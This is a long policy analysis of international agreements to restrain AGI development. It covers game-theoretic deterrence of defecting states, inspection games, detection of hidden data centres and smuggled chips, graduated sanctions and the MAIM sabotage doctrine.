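The threat easily deters defection when AGI is probably many rounds away, but a state gains more by defecting when AGI will probably arrive in the current round. Defection and restraint have equal value when p is about 0.44, so with these numbers states keep to restraint as long as AGI has less than a 56% chance of arriving in the round.

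The result then depends on how long a round is. A defector in this model races alone for one round before its rival responds, so a round is the time the rival needs to notice and react. The value 1 − p is the chance that AGI arrives before that response. That chance is small if AGI is a decade away and the members respond within months, but the same response time may be far too long if a defector is already close to breakout.

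Several assumptions make cooperation look easier than it would be. The researchers assume that each country always learns of a defection after one round. They also assume that racing improves a country's chance of being first without making AGI arrive sooner, whereas a real defector would presumably speed up its arrival and so lower p. Finally, they keep p constant, though they acknowledge that it may change as knowledge accumulates. If governments expect p to fall below the threshold eventually, they also expect restraint to fail at that point, which weakens the threat that deters defection in earlier rounds.

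The interim returns matter even more. With C = 2 and D = 1, two countries that hold back earn twice as much in the interim as two that race. If D were also 2, the condition would fail at every value of p. A government that expects faster development to bring earlier profits has no reason to accept that C is larger than D.

A greater fear of catastrophe makes the condition easier to meet. If c is 2 instead of 1, it holds at every p with the original returns, because the one-round game is already a trust dilemma. The prize that ends the game is therefore mainly a problem for governments that think the danger of racing is small compared with the advantage of being first.

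### False alarms

An inspector can make two kinds of mistake. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) defines them as a false alarm about someone who has acted legally and a failure to raise the alarm about someone who hasn't. The condition so far has included only missed violations. If a complying state also has a chance α of suffering the punishment, compliance is no longer worth zero, and deterrence requires

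d × s > (G + αL) / (G + L).

If G equals L and α is 0.1, the required chance of detection rises from 0.5 to 0.55, because a state that might be punished even when it complies has less to lose by cheating.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, study this difficulty in a cartel whose members have agreed to restrict output. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price falls both when a firm cheats and when demand is weak. The firms can police themselves by restricting output as long as the price stays above a certain level. When it drops below that level, they all compete for several periods before restricting output again.

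If the firms set the rule well, none of them cheats. Price wars still break out, but only after a fall in demand. The firms may even realise that nobody has cheated, but they still have to fight the price war, because cheating would become safe if they excused a low price whenever weak demand could explain it.

AI chips create a similar ambiguity. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a government that claims to have lost chips in transit when it has really sent them to a secret data centre. If members always accepted this excuse, any government could use it to cheat, but if they never accepted it, they would eventually punish a government that had told the truth.

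False alarms make the grim trigger a poor rule for a treaty. If the chance of a false alarm is 5% each year, the agreement has a 40% chance of collapsing within ten years even if everyone complies. A temporary punishment like the cartel's avoids this, but it suits violations whose gains are also temporary, such as the extra sales a firm makes by underselling its rivals for a month. A state that reaches AGI may keep its advantage for good, so to stop it the members might have to act severely before breakout, on evidence that could be mistaken.

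### Why some cheating persists

Inspectors have incentives too, which mathematicians began to study during the Cold War, when the United States wanted to know how to monitor arms agreements with the Soviet Union. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) asked how best to spread a limited number of inspections over a series of events, such as items leaving a weapons production line or tremors that might be nuclear tests.

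In the simplest inspection game, each inspection costs something, so the inspector would rather not visit a state that is complying. If the state always complied, the inspector would stop coming and the state would then cheat, so neither can settle on one course of action. As *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) notes, such games typically have a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random with fixed probabilities.

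Suppose an inspection always exposes a violation and punishment always follows. In equilibrium, the inspector visits with probability G/(G + L), where G is the state's gain from cheating undetected and L is its loss from getting caught. This leaves the state indifferent between complying and cheating. The state cheats just often enough that the expected benefit of a visit equals its cost. If a visit costs the inspector 1 unit and exposing a violation saves it 20, the state cheats 5% of the time.

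A heavier penalty lets the inspector visit less often, and the state keeps cheating at the same 5% rate. Cheating would fall if inspections were cheaper or if the inspector cared more about violations.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, restates Dresher's problem for a state that can count the inspector's visits. Take two periods and one inspection, with a successful violation worth 1 to the state and a detected one costing it 1. In the first period, the inspector visits with probability one third and the state violates with probability one third. If the inspector has come and found nothing, the state can safely violate in the second period. Over both periods it commits a violation five times in nine, and the inspector catches only one in five of those violations.

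The outcome is better if the inspector can commit in advance to a random schedule and cannot save money later by skipping visits. In the simplest game, committing to an inspection rate slightly above G/(G + L) makes compliance the better choice and stops cheating. In the two-period game, the state complies while the inspector still has a visit left, so the chance of a violation falls from five in nine to about one in three. Members of an AI agreement could approximate this commitment by giving inspectors a budget that no government can cut in a quiet year, and by never letting a state know that the visits have run out.

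von Stengel also considers a state that commits several violations, such as thefts of nuclear material that add up to a bomb. The inspector's best schedule doesn't depend on how many thefts have already succeeded, which is fortunate, since an inspector would not know. But this result requires a penalty that rises in proportion to the reward. The last step towards a decisive weapon is worth far more than the earlier ones, and there may be no penalty to match it.

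An agreement with many members has to divide its inspectors among them. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* examines the case of two states, where inspections can miss violations. If a small team would find almost nothing and only a large one has a real chance of detecting a violation, the inspectors should all go to one state, chosen at random. If the first few inspectors sent to a state are the most productive, the inspectors should split up and cover both states.

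The simplest games end at detection, as if s were 1. *Inspection games in arms control*, by Avenhaus and colleagues, describes how perceived failures in Iraq and North Korea helped turn researchers towards the link between the technical and political sides of verification.

### When the penalty is a new race

Members may be able to deter a defector without sanctions if they can quickly start racing too. Aarne and Petrie analyse this possibility for agreements that rely on special hardware attached to AI chips. The hardware could report what a chip had computed or block forbidden computations.

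They value continued cooperation at 1, winning the race at 1.5, and either losing it or suffering a catastrophe at 0. They assume that an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Defection is worth 1.5 × 0.9 times the defector's chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs, which exceeds the value of cooperation only if that chance is above 74%. In the basic condition, G is 0.5 and L is 1, so the threat works if defection fails more than a third of the time, either because a catastrophe occurs or because the rival wins.

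Two equal rivals that started together would each have a 50% chance of winning. Verification therefore stabilises the agreement if it exposes a violation before a head start raises the defector's chance to 74%, even if it doesn't prevent the violation or lead to any other penalty. Aarne and Petrie think near-continuous verification could meet this standard.

Their conclusion depends on the assumed payoffs. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%, which leaves little room for a head start. They also concede that equating defeat with catastrophe is unrealistic, since a state would probably rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI. Valuing defeat at 0.5 lowers the limit from 74% to 61%. With both changes, a state does better by defecting even without a head start.

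Verification alone can also make an agreement more dangerous, because every member keeps powerful chips that it could use to start forbidden work at any moment. This lets the others respond quickly to a defector, but if the agreement broke down, all of them could suddenly use methods they had given up. If governments believed that a brief burst of unrestricted work could bring a decisive advantage, each would have reason to defect first. Aarne and Petrie do not find this plausible at present, because with near-continuous verification the decisive step would have to take only hours.

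Chips that block forbidden work would prevent a sudden breakout, but a state that secretly learned to unlock its own chips could race while its rivals' chips were still restricted. Its lead would grow during the time the rivals needed to remove the restrictions. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie expect agreements based on verification to be more stable than those that rely on such chips.

Punishing a violation by restarting the race also endangers the country that does it. In Gan's main example, a country that discovers a violation gets a payoff of 1.0 from resuming development and 0.6 from continuing to wait, so it resumes. In another of Gan's scenarios, a race between the two countries carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower advance than race, and the follower can work this out. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research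 have made a race less dangerous.

If two racers are more dangerous than one, a greater fear of catastrophe makes governments more willing to sign an agreement but less willing to enforce it by racing. They would then have to rely on penalties that don't speed up AI development, such as cutting off a defector's trade or chip supply. In RAND's model, this fear does not weaken enforcement, because a second racer adds nothing to the risk.

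## Whether a secret AI project would be detected in time

Sanctions or a renewed race can stop a defector only if the other members learn of the violation before breakout. Their inspectors must find data centres that governments have not declared and confirm that declared ones do only permitted work. Premise 3 depends mainly on finding undeclared sites, which designers of agreements have studied less. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that the proposals focus more on monitoring known facilities.

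Studies of hidden computing usually measure it in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of an H100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) of electricity.

### Checking declared sites

At a declared site, inspectors can work beside the machines, watch them through tamper-proof cameras and measure the chips' power use and network traffic. They can also rerun part of a declared computation to see whether it gives the declared result. If doubts remain, the members can have the site switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect these methods to be enough, largely because that last resort is always available. But they consider only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home.

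Governments could start using inspectors and cameras soon, but equipment that would make inspection less intrusive is further off. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concluded that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Its assumptions about technology and politics were deliberately pessimistic, but one of its schemes requires new single-purpose hardware inside the data centres.

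Forecasters at the AI Futures Project are more optimistic. Their scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a course called Plan A, in which the United States and China let companies keep developing AI under a shared ceiling, in data centres that each country can inspect. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. He wrote part of the scenario and has recommended grants to groups developing the technology, so he is not an independent judge. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, put the cost of the first hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, adding perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Some methods are still at the research stage. For example, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), on recognising training from a site's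 electricity use, appeared only in October.

Declared sites are easier to check if the project is exclusive, meaning that members have banned all large training runs outside the joint facility. Any such run is then a violation, even if a government says it is for medical research or a commercial product. Under an inspection-only agreement that lets companies train large models, inspectors have to establish what each run produced and whether it followed the rules, preferably without exposing trade secrets.

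Inspectors would still have to distinguish training from ordinary use, because chips outside the project would keep running existing models for customers. A ban without a joint project raises the same problem. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. They would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

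The 16-chip limit is more useful for enforcing the prohibition than the approval rule. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, 16 of them would take five years to reach 10²⁴ operations but 18 days to reach 10²². Members could therefore enforce the prohibition largely by counting chips, but they would need other ways to find smaller runs that lacked approval.

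### Following the chips

Chip factories offer the earliest warning, because inspectors can record a chip there before anyone can misuse it. Few companies can make the hardware that advanced AI needs. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines that the leading factories use. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today.

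Inspectors would also have to check that nobody had tampered with the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest dismantling or closely testing about one in every thousand chips fitted with the security hardware they propose. If someone slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, the testers would have a 63% chance of examining at least one. The chance would be over 99% for 5,000 altered chips but under 10% for 100.

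American export controls are a practical test of how well governments track chips, and the results are poor. According to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, the Chinese company Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies (unpackaged processors) from TSMC before the American government found out. News of planned controls on high-speed memory also leaked nearly six months before they took effect, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. Long public negotiations over an AI project would give every government a similar opportunity to stockpile.

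Smuggling of finished chips has also been extensive. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, but such evidence usually surfaces after the chips have arrived. Smuggled chips do not necessarily go to secret government projects, and China would presumably help track chips if it joined an agreement, but smuggling reached this scale despite US efforts to stop it.

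Knowing who bought a chip also does not reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company. It looked only for large data centres, and found those housing just 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden project today.

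If governments could track every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. A defector could no longer add to its hidden stock, which would wear out and fall behind newer chips.

### Finding an undeclared site

A large data centre is conspicuous from space mainly because of its cooling equipment. One with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space but must remove 10 MW of heat, so it has cooling towers that would normally serve a much larger building. The towers are built before the chips start running, so satellite images may reveal the site before any training takes place.

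The evidence that satellites work at this size comes from a single open study. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four below it. A 1 MW site has the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 0.1 MW site fits inside a 12-metre container. Intelligence agencies may do better than open researchers, but a government might also disguise its site. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore cannot rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be hard to hide.

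Electricity records reveal a site only after it has begun to draw power, and members need help from the utilities to obtain the records. Data centres use power steadily day and night, which distinguishes them from most commercial buildings but not from aluminium smelters, paper mills or cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency sites. By one estimate, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. Inspectors could visit that many, but there would be far too many candidates below 1 MW.

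Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), also from MIRI, estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. Military reactors already generate this much, so a government might not need to take the power from a public grid.

Staff movements could give an earlier warning. A secret project needs specialists, and several of them leaving their usual jobs at once might attract attention before construction is finished. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only MIRI's two include monitoring where researchers work. A joint project would make this monitoring easier, since it would employ many of the leading specialists and its managers would know when they left. But the departures would not show where the specialists had gone, and a small project would cause fewer of them.

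The remaining sources are spies, interviews and whistleblowers. They can reveal a project's purpose as well as its existence, at any stage from the first plans to years after work has begun. Scher and Thiergart rate these methods as highly feasible and available within a year. That is an estimate of how soon members could start using them, not how long they would take to find a project. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that human sources will become more important as AI makes technical surveillance cheap and disinformation widespread.

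Judging by the public record, searching for foreign AI projects does not yet appear to be a routine task for intelligence agencies. The Institute for Progress still recommends that American agencies "develop and operationalize" ways to monitor other countries' AI computing without those countries' help.

### How much a government could hide, and for how long

The AI Futures Project estimates with 80% confidence that, under Plan A, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. It assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement takes effect and that both governments carry out their plans competently. A reader quotes this range in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, along with a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

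The world would need over 100 million H100-equivalents for 1.5 million to be no more than 1.4% of the total, and it has far fewer now. The same percentages of today's 20.2 million chips come to between 20,000 and 280,000, which overlaps with the range that Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out.

The estimate does not include the chance of finding the project later. It also requires unambiguous evidence, and the United States might have strong suspicions well before it had that. The forecasters disagreed with one another while preparing the estimate and acknowledge substantial uncertainty.

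According to Alexander, the forecasters also calculate that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If so, the hidden capacity would be very large in Koopmanschap and Barten's terms, but inspectors could miss it for years and still usually find it in time. Gan's inspectors, who take 31 months on average, would have a 98% chance of finding the project within ten years, compared with 32% within 12 months.

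The estimate that a hidden project would need a decade depends on two features of Plan A: the legal projects keep growing and have nearly all the world's chips, and the two governments hold back research into more efficient methods. Because a hidden project can copy a method but not a data centre, the forecasters want progress to come from larger data centres. A reader asked what would stop the hidden researchers from rediscovering the restricted methods. If they could, they might need far less than a decade.

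### How cheaper training reduces what inspectors can see

A RAND report on the theft of AI methods estimates that improved methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The current rate may differ, but this one is enough to show the problem.

Suppose training a dangerous capability now takes 10²⁷ operations, which is the highest limit in the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared. At the same chip speed as before, finishing in one year would take about 79,000 H100s. The table shows how the requirement shrinks if the computation needed falls to a third of its previous level each year. The last column also assumes that the defector can obtain new chips, and that these do about 1.6 times as much work per watt with each passing year, as Scher and Thiergart expect.

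| Years from now | Operations needed | H100-equivalents for a one-year run | Power with today's chips | Power with the newest chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 79,000 | 79 MW | 79 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 26,000 | 26 MW | 17 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 8,800 | 9 MW | 3 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 3 MW | 0.7 MW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 1 MW | 0.15 MW |

After two years, the site falls below 10 MW, the level under which satellites cannot reliably detect it even if the government makes no effort to disguise it. If members restricted research enough that the requirement only halved each year, this would take three years.

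Better training methods also shorten breakout time. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years for the run with today's methods, but less than 11 months with those available two years later. With Gan's average detection time of 31 months, the chance of finding the site before the run ends falls from 95% to 29%.

Scher and colleagues believe their proposed agreement would prevent superintelligence if governments implemented it today, but acknowledge that advances in AI could weaken it. They would therefore restrict research into better training methods as well as the training itself. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as dangerous AI takes less computation to train. They expect monitoring known chips and tracking new ones to still work, but to cost more.

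Cheaper training helps a defector most when the members have paused or slowed their own AI development. Under a moratorium, or a slow project like MAGIC, a defector only has to pass a level that the others have agreed not to exceed. A joint project that keeps advancing can use the same new methods on far more chips, so a small hidden project may never catch up. MacAskill's faster project would have this protection, but it would also take more of the risks that the agreement is meant to avoid. Some capabilities, such as designing biological weapons, could be dangerous even if the government that had them was well behind the joint project.

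### Whether a secret project has to be large

Katzke and Futerman consider a secret project to build superintelligence "likely impossible given the scale required". They add that it would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy, the conditions under which they think verification has worked in the past.

No government could plausibly hide a site as large as those projected for the biggest AI projects. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer will need 9 gigawatts in 2030 if growth continues, 900 times the size at which satellite detection appears to become reliable. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers a national programme of 7.4 gigawatts and finds that chips would limit it sooner than electricity.

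But these sizes are for projects racing at full speed against other large projects. If everyone else has stopped, a defector may need much less. The 1.5 million H100-equivalents in the AI Futures Project's median estimate could perform the 10²⁷ operations in the example in under three weeks, if they could all work together. The forecasters' breakout time of over a decade therefore rests on the assumption that a decisive advantage requires far more computation than this.

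The chips also do not have to be in one place. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reported a Google DeepMind method that reduces the communication needed for training across distant data centres by a factor of 100. He pointed out that distributed training breaks an assumption behind much AI policy, that governments can control development by watching large data centres. But distributed training does not reduce the number of chips a defector has to acquire, so tracking sales would still help. Using more sites also creates more chances for a leak. If inspectors had a 5% chance each year of finding any given site, they would have a 40% chance each year of finding at least one of ten.

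It is harder to determine how small a dangerous project could become. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic argued that researchers would probably find a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, so limits on large data centres would only delay the danger. Another participant replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power. If so, a small laboratory would be unlikely to discover such an algorithm. Neither could prove their claim, and inspectors might not learn who was right until someone had found the algorithm.

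Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore strongest when a government has to build everything from scratch and wants to finish quickly, and much weaker when the government already has a hidden stock of chips and can wait for better methods.

Theft could shorten breakout more than either. RAND warns that stolen methods could save a government years of work. A stolen model could save it the whole training run, leaving inspectors with no run to discover. The thief would still need chips to use and improve the model, but far fewer than its developers needed to train it. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how a state could combine hacking, recruited insiders and hardware tampering over years. An exclusive project would be an especially attractive target because it would hold the most capable model in the world. The other members would then depend on the project's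 own security to find out in time, since satellites and chip records would show nothing unusual.

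## Graduated punishment and whether anyone would carry it out

Suppose inspectors find a secret data centre months before it is too late to act. According to premise 4, the other members would then punish the government that built it, and that government would lose more from the punishment than it had gained. In the condition for deterrence, d × s > G/(G + L), this premise concerns s, the chance that the members take action that works, and L, the defector's loss if they do. Agreeing on mild penalties can raise s and agreeing on severe ones can raise L, but members are usually least willing to impose the penalties that would hurt the defector most.

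### Starting small or starting with the worst

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom made the best-known case for starting with small punishments. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she examined communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for generations without ruining them. They typically relied on graduated sanctions. Farmers near Valencia rarely took water out of turn, even though the fines for doing so were small.

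Neighbours who would hesitate to ruin someone will still fine him, and they can refund the fine if he turns out to be innocent. An offender who still has something to lose also has a reason to stop. An AI agreement could work the same way. A government that would not break off trade with a major partner over some missing chips might agree to suspend the partner's access to the project's models for a month. It could restore access if the chips turned up in a warehouse.

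The economist Dilip Abreu's work on repeated games suggests the opposite. In *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (1988), he showed that if players can sustain a pattern of cooperation at all, they can sustain it by answering every violation, large or small, with the harshest credible punishment. Milder penalties never make cooperation easier to sustain and may make it harder. A punishment is credible if the punishers would do worse by refusing to carry it out. Abreu ensures this by treating a refusal as a new violation, so a player who lets a defector off is punished in turn.

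When RAND's one-round game is repeated, a permanent return to racing is the harshest punishment available, because a country that races always gets at least 5 a round. If members could also use sanctions to hold a defector to 3 a round, the patience (δ) needed to deter defection would fall from 0.375 to 0.6/(6.6 − 3), or about 0.17, so even quite impatient governments would cooperate.

Punishment works only if the members would actually impose it. In a village, the other households can punish a guard who ignores a violation, but if the United States chose not to punish China, nobody could punish the United States. Under Abreu's theorem, the best penalty is therefore the harshest one that the members would carry out, and among great powers that may be mild.

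Speed is a more serious objection to graduated sanctions. Stealing water does not give a farmer control of the canal, but a government close to breakout may put itself beyond any later penalty. In Gan's main example, inspection is just good enough to deter defection if the rival has 12 months to respond. If the members spent six of those months on warnings and mild sanctions, the inspectors would have to find the violation in the first six. They would have an 18% chance of doing so, but deterrence requires 32%, so they would need to work twice as fast.

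Members could instead match the first penalty to the violation, with a warning for a late declaration and immediate disconnection for a hidden training run. But they would have to judge how close the defector was to breakout. This depends partly on its training methods, which inspectors are much less likely to see than its chips.

### The penalties proposed for AI

A joint project can impose the mildest penalties itself, by restricting a member's access to the project's models. Trade penalties come next. MIRI proposes that members of a ban on superintelligence deny AI chips and chip-making equipment to countries that refuse to join, and ban imports of those countries' AI services. Members should find the import ban fairly easy to keep up, because it protects their own AI companies from foreign competitors with no safety costs. If these measures failed, members would move on to wider sanctions,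 then cyberattacks, and finally seizing or disabling hardware.

Scher and colleagues turned a similar ladder into treaty articles. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes their draft as an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would join later. The two governments would be the first members of its Executive Council. A government accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council then called for an inspection, the government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the offender give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

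Protective actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Any party could take them without the Council's permission if it had credible evidence that a state, member or not, was trying to develop superintelligence or was about to. Except in an emergency, the party taking action would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would also have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could not use the action to annex territory or change a regime.

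The Council would review each action afterwards and could penalise a party that had gone too far. Article XII of an earlier text, which accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also required the Council to report to a conference of all the parties. Without that requirement, the review is a weaker safeguard against the two governments that initially make up the Council.

The draft would also require a government that openly withdrew to give 12 months' notice, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and accept that others might still use force if it then pursued superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

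Proposed optional safeguards include switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. With expiring licences, members would punish a defector by not renewing its licences, whereas with every other penalty the defector benefits when members hesitate.

### Deterrence by sabotage

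Some strategists expect governments to sabotage one another's projects even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In Delaney's reconstruction of their argument, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, great powers will fear that a rival's sole possession of superintelligence would threaten their survival, so they will use force to prevent it. They might begin with covert operations that spoil training runs and escalate to missile strikes on data centres and the power plants that supply them. A government that expected this would not try for dominance.

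An international project could use MAIM as its most severe punishment for defectors. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a treaty would hold without a threat of force, but critics have questioned whether the threat would work.

One difficulty is knowing when to act. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, since everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, while AI development has no comparable event. A state that sabotages an AI project also has to strike a rival that has not attacked anyone, whereas a state that retaliates after a nuclear attack has already suffered the worst.

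Governments would also have to notice the danger in time to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that following a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) compares the proposal with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for countries to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Yudkowsky's call assumes that, at some stage of AI progress, others can both notice a project and stop it before it produces smarter-than-human systems. There might be no such stage if the decisive step were a better training method running on existing chips.

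Even a government that knew when to act might not be able to. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr assessed the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, later written by one of the three, restates their main objection that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if covert sabotage fails, only open strikes remain, which they consider an unstable basis for deterrence.

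Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) repeat the original prediction that threatened states will consider sabotage whatever strategists recommend. They argue that the right stabilising measures can turn this impulse into deterrence. If the prediction is correct, critics can show that MAIM is dangerous without showing that governments can avoid it. But the prediction doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, since states may attempt sabotage because deterrence has failed.

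*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) responds more directly to the worries about observation and capability. Stability requires each side to see enough of the other's work and to be able to sabotage it, and governments can make both easier. For example, they could open data centres to inspection and build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

But each government would prefer its own data centres to be well protected and its rival's to be exposed. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to seek stability by making its AI industry more resilient. Mueller was also one of the three critics at RAND. A resilient industry gives a government less reason to panic about an attack, but it also makes that government harder to stop if it defects.

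The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS) combines MAIM with a joint project. An international organisation would concentrate most frontier compute in a few facilities. If a member violated the rules, the organisation would cut its access first to the most advanced models, then to all advanced models, and finally to general computing power. Each harsher step would require more votes. Separately, a minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch off the chips at any facility. As a last resort, a state could attack a facility with missiles.

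The off-switch makes punishment easy to carry out and prevents a majority from protecting a favoured project. But if 20 countries had equal votes, any six of them could also halt the project's work over an unrelated quarrel. The switch doesn't work against hidden chips or chips from which a government has removed it, so MSADS relies on the same strikes as MAIM for those.

MSADS offers a reply to Wildeford's point about red lines. Nuclear powers often leave their thresholds vague so that they don't have to escalate automatically to protect their credibility, and AI powers could do the same. But that vagueness also lets a defector hope that other governments will hold back.

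### Who would do the punishing

Punishment protects every member, but the burden falls on the members that carry it out. Suppose that any one of n members could stop a defector alone, that acting lowers a member's payoff by K, and that each member gains V if somebody acts. A member that acts gets V − K, while one that waits gets V if another member acts and nothing otherwise. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma.

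If identical members decide independently, they settle on a probability of acting at which each is indifferent between acting and waiting. For any one member, the chance that none of the others acts is then K/V, and the chance that nobody acts is (K/V) raised to the power n/(n − 1). The table shows the chance that at least one member acts.

| Cost as a share of the benefit (K/V) | 1 member | 2 members | 5 members | 10 members |
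|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

A response becomes less likely as membership grows, especially when the punisher would lose a lot by acting. If G equals L and a member would lose half as much by punishing a defector as it would gain from the punishment, a project with ten members would need to detect at least 93% of defections to deter them.

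Real members would differ, and the strongest would often have the most to lose from a rival's breakout. The others could reasonably expect it to act, so s would depend mainly on one or two governments. MIRI similarly envisages the large economies doing much of the early work on monitoring, the costs of which weigh most heavily on small countries and may make them hesitate to join.

An embargo is harder to organise than a strike because it needs every important supplier to take part. As more suppliers withdraw, the remaining ones can charge the defector more, so each has more reason to keep selling. Advanced chips are an exception for now because they have so few suppliers that a handful of governments could cut a country off.

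Members may also prefer to forgive. A government caught with a secret data centre might offer to open it to inspectors in return for avoiding sanctions. By accepting, the other members would get what they wanted and lose nothing. But if governments expect such a deal, L is close to zero, and no detection rate can deter them from cheating.

Game theorists therefore look for punishments that the punishers would not want to bargain away. In MacAskill's plan, the members could divide an expelled country's equity among themselves, which would give them a reason to carry out the expulsion, but also a reason to accuse one another of violations.

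A great power can also block a collective decision, a problem that divided American and Soviet negotiators over atomic energy in 1946. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council must agree by consensus to inspect a suspected site. While the United States and China are the Council's only members, either can veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft avoids this veto by letting each government run its own verification and take protective actions without a vote. This keeps enforcement possible, but only by allowing one government to judge the evidence and use force against another.

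### A small state that imports its chips

Premise 4 is strongest when applied to a small state with no chip industry and no powerful ally. If China, the United States and their close allies all took part, MIRI considers it virtually impossible for any outsider to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. Members would also monitor their own data centres, so the state could not easily rent computing power abroad. Most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both, so those two governments could also use trade to apply pressure.

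Under a chip embargo, the state would keep the chips it already had. In the last section's example, a dangerous training run took almost eight years on 10,000 H100s. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year and the state could not replace them, the run would take about 17 years, which should give the members ample time to respond.

Better training methods would undo much of this. With the methods available two years later in the same example, the state could complete the run in about 14 months, even with its shrinking stock. An embargo therefore works best before a state has built up a stock, and members would need another way to stop a state that already had one.

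The project's members would probably be willing to punish a small state. They could sabotage its data centre, or threaten to destroy it, without much fear of retaliation. A small state with nuclear weapons or a great-power protector would be harder to punish, because a strike could draw the members into the kind of war they would risk by attacking a great power.

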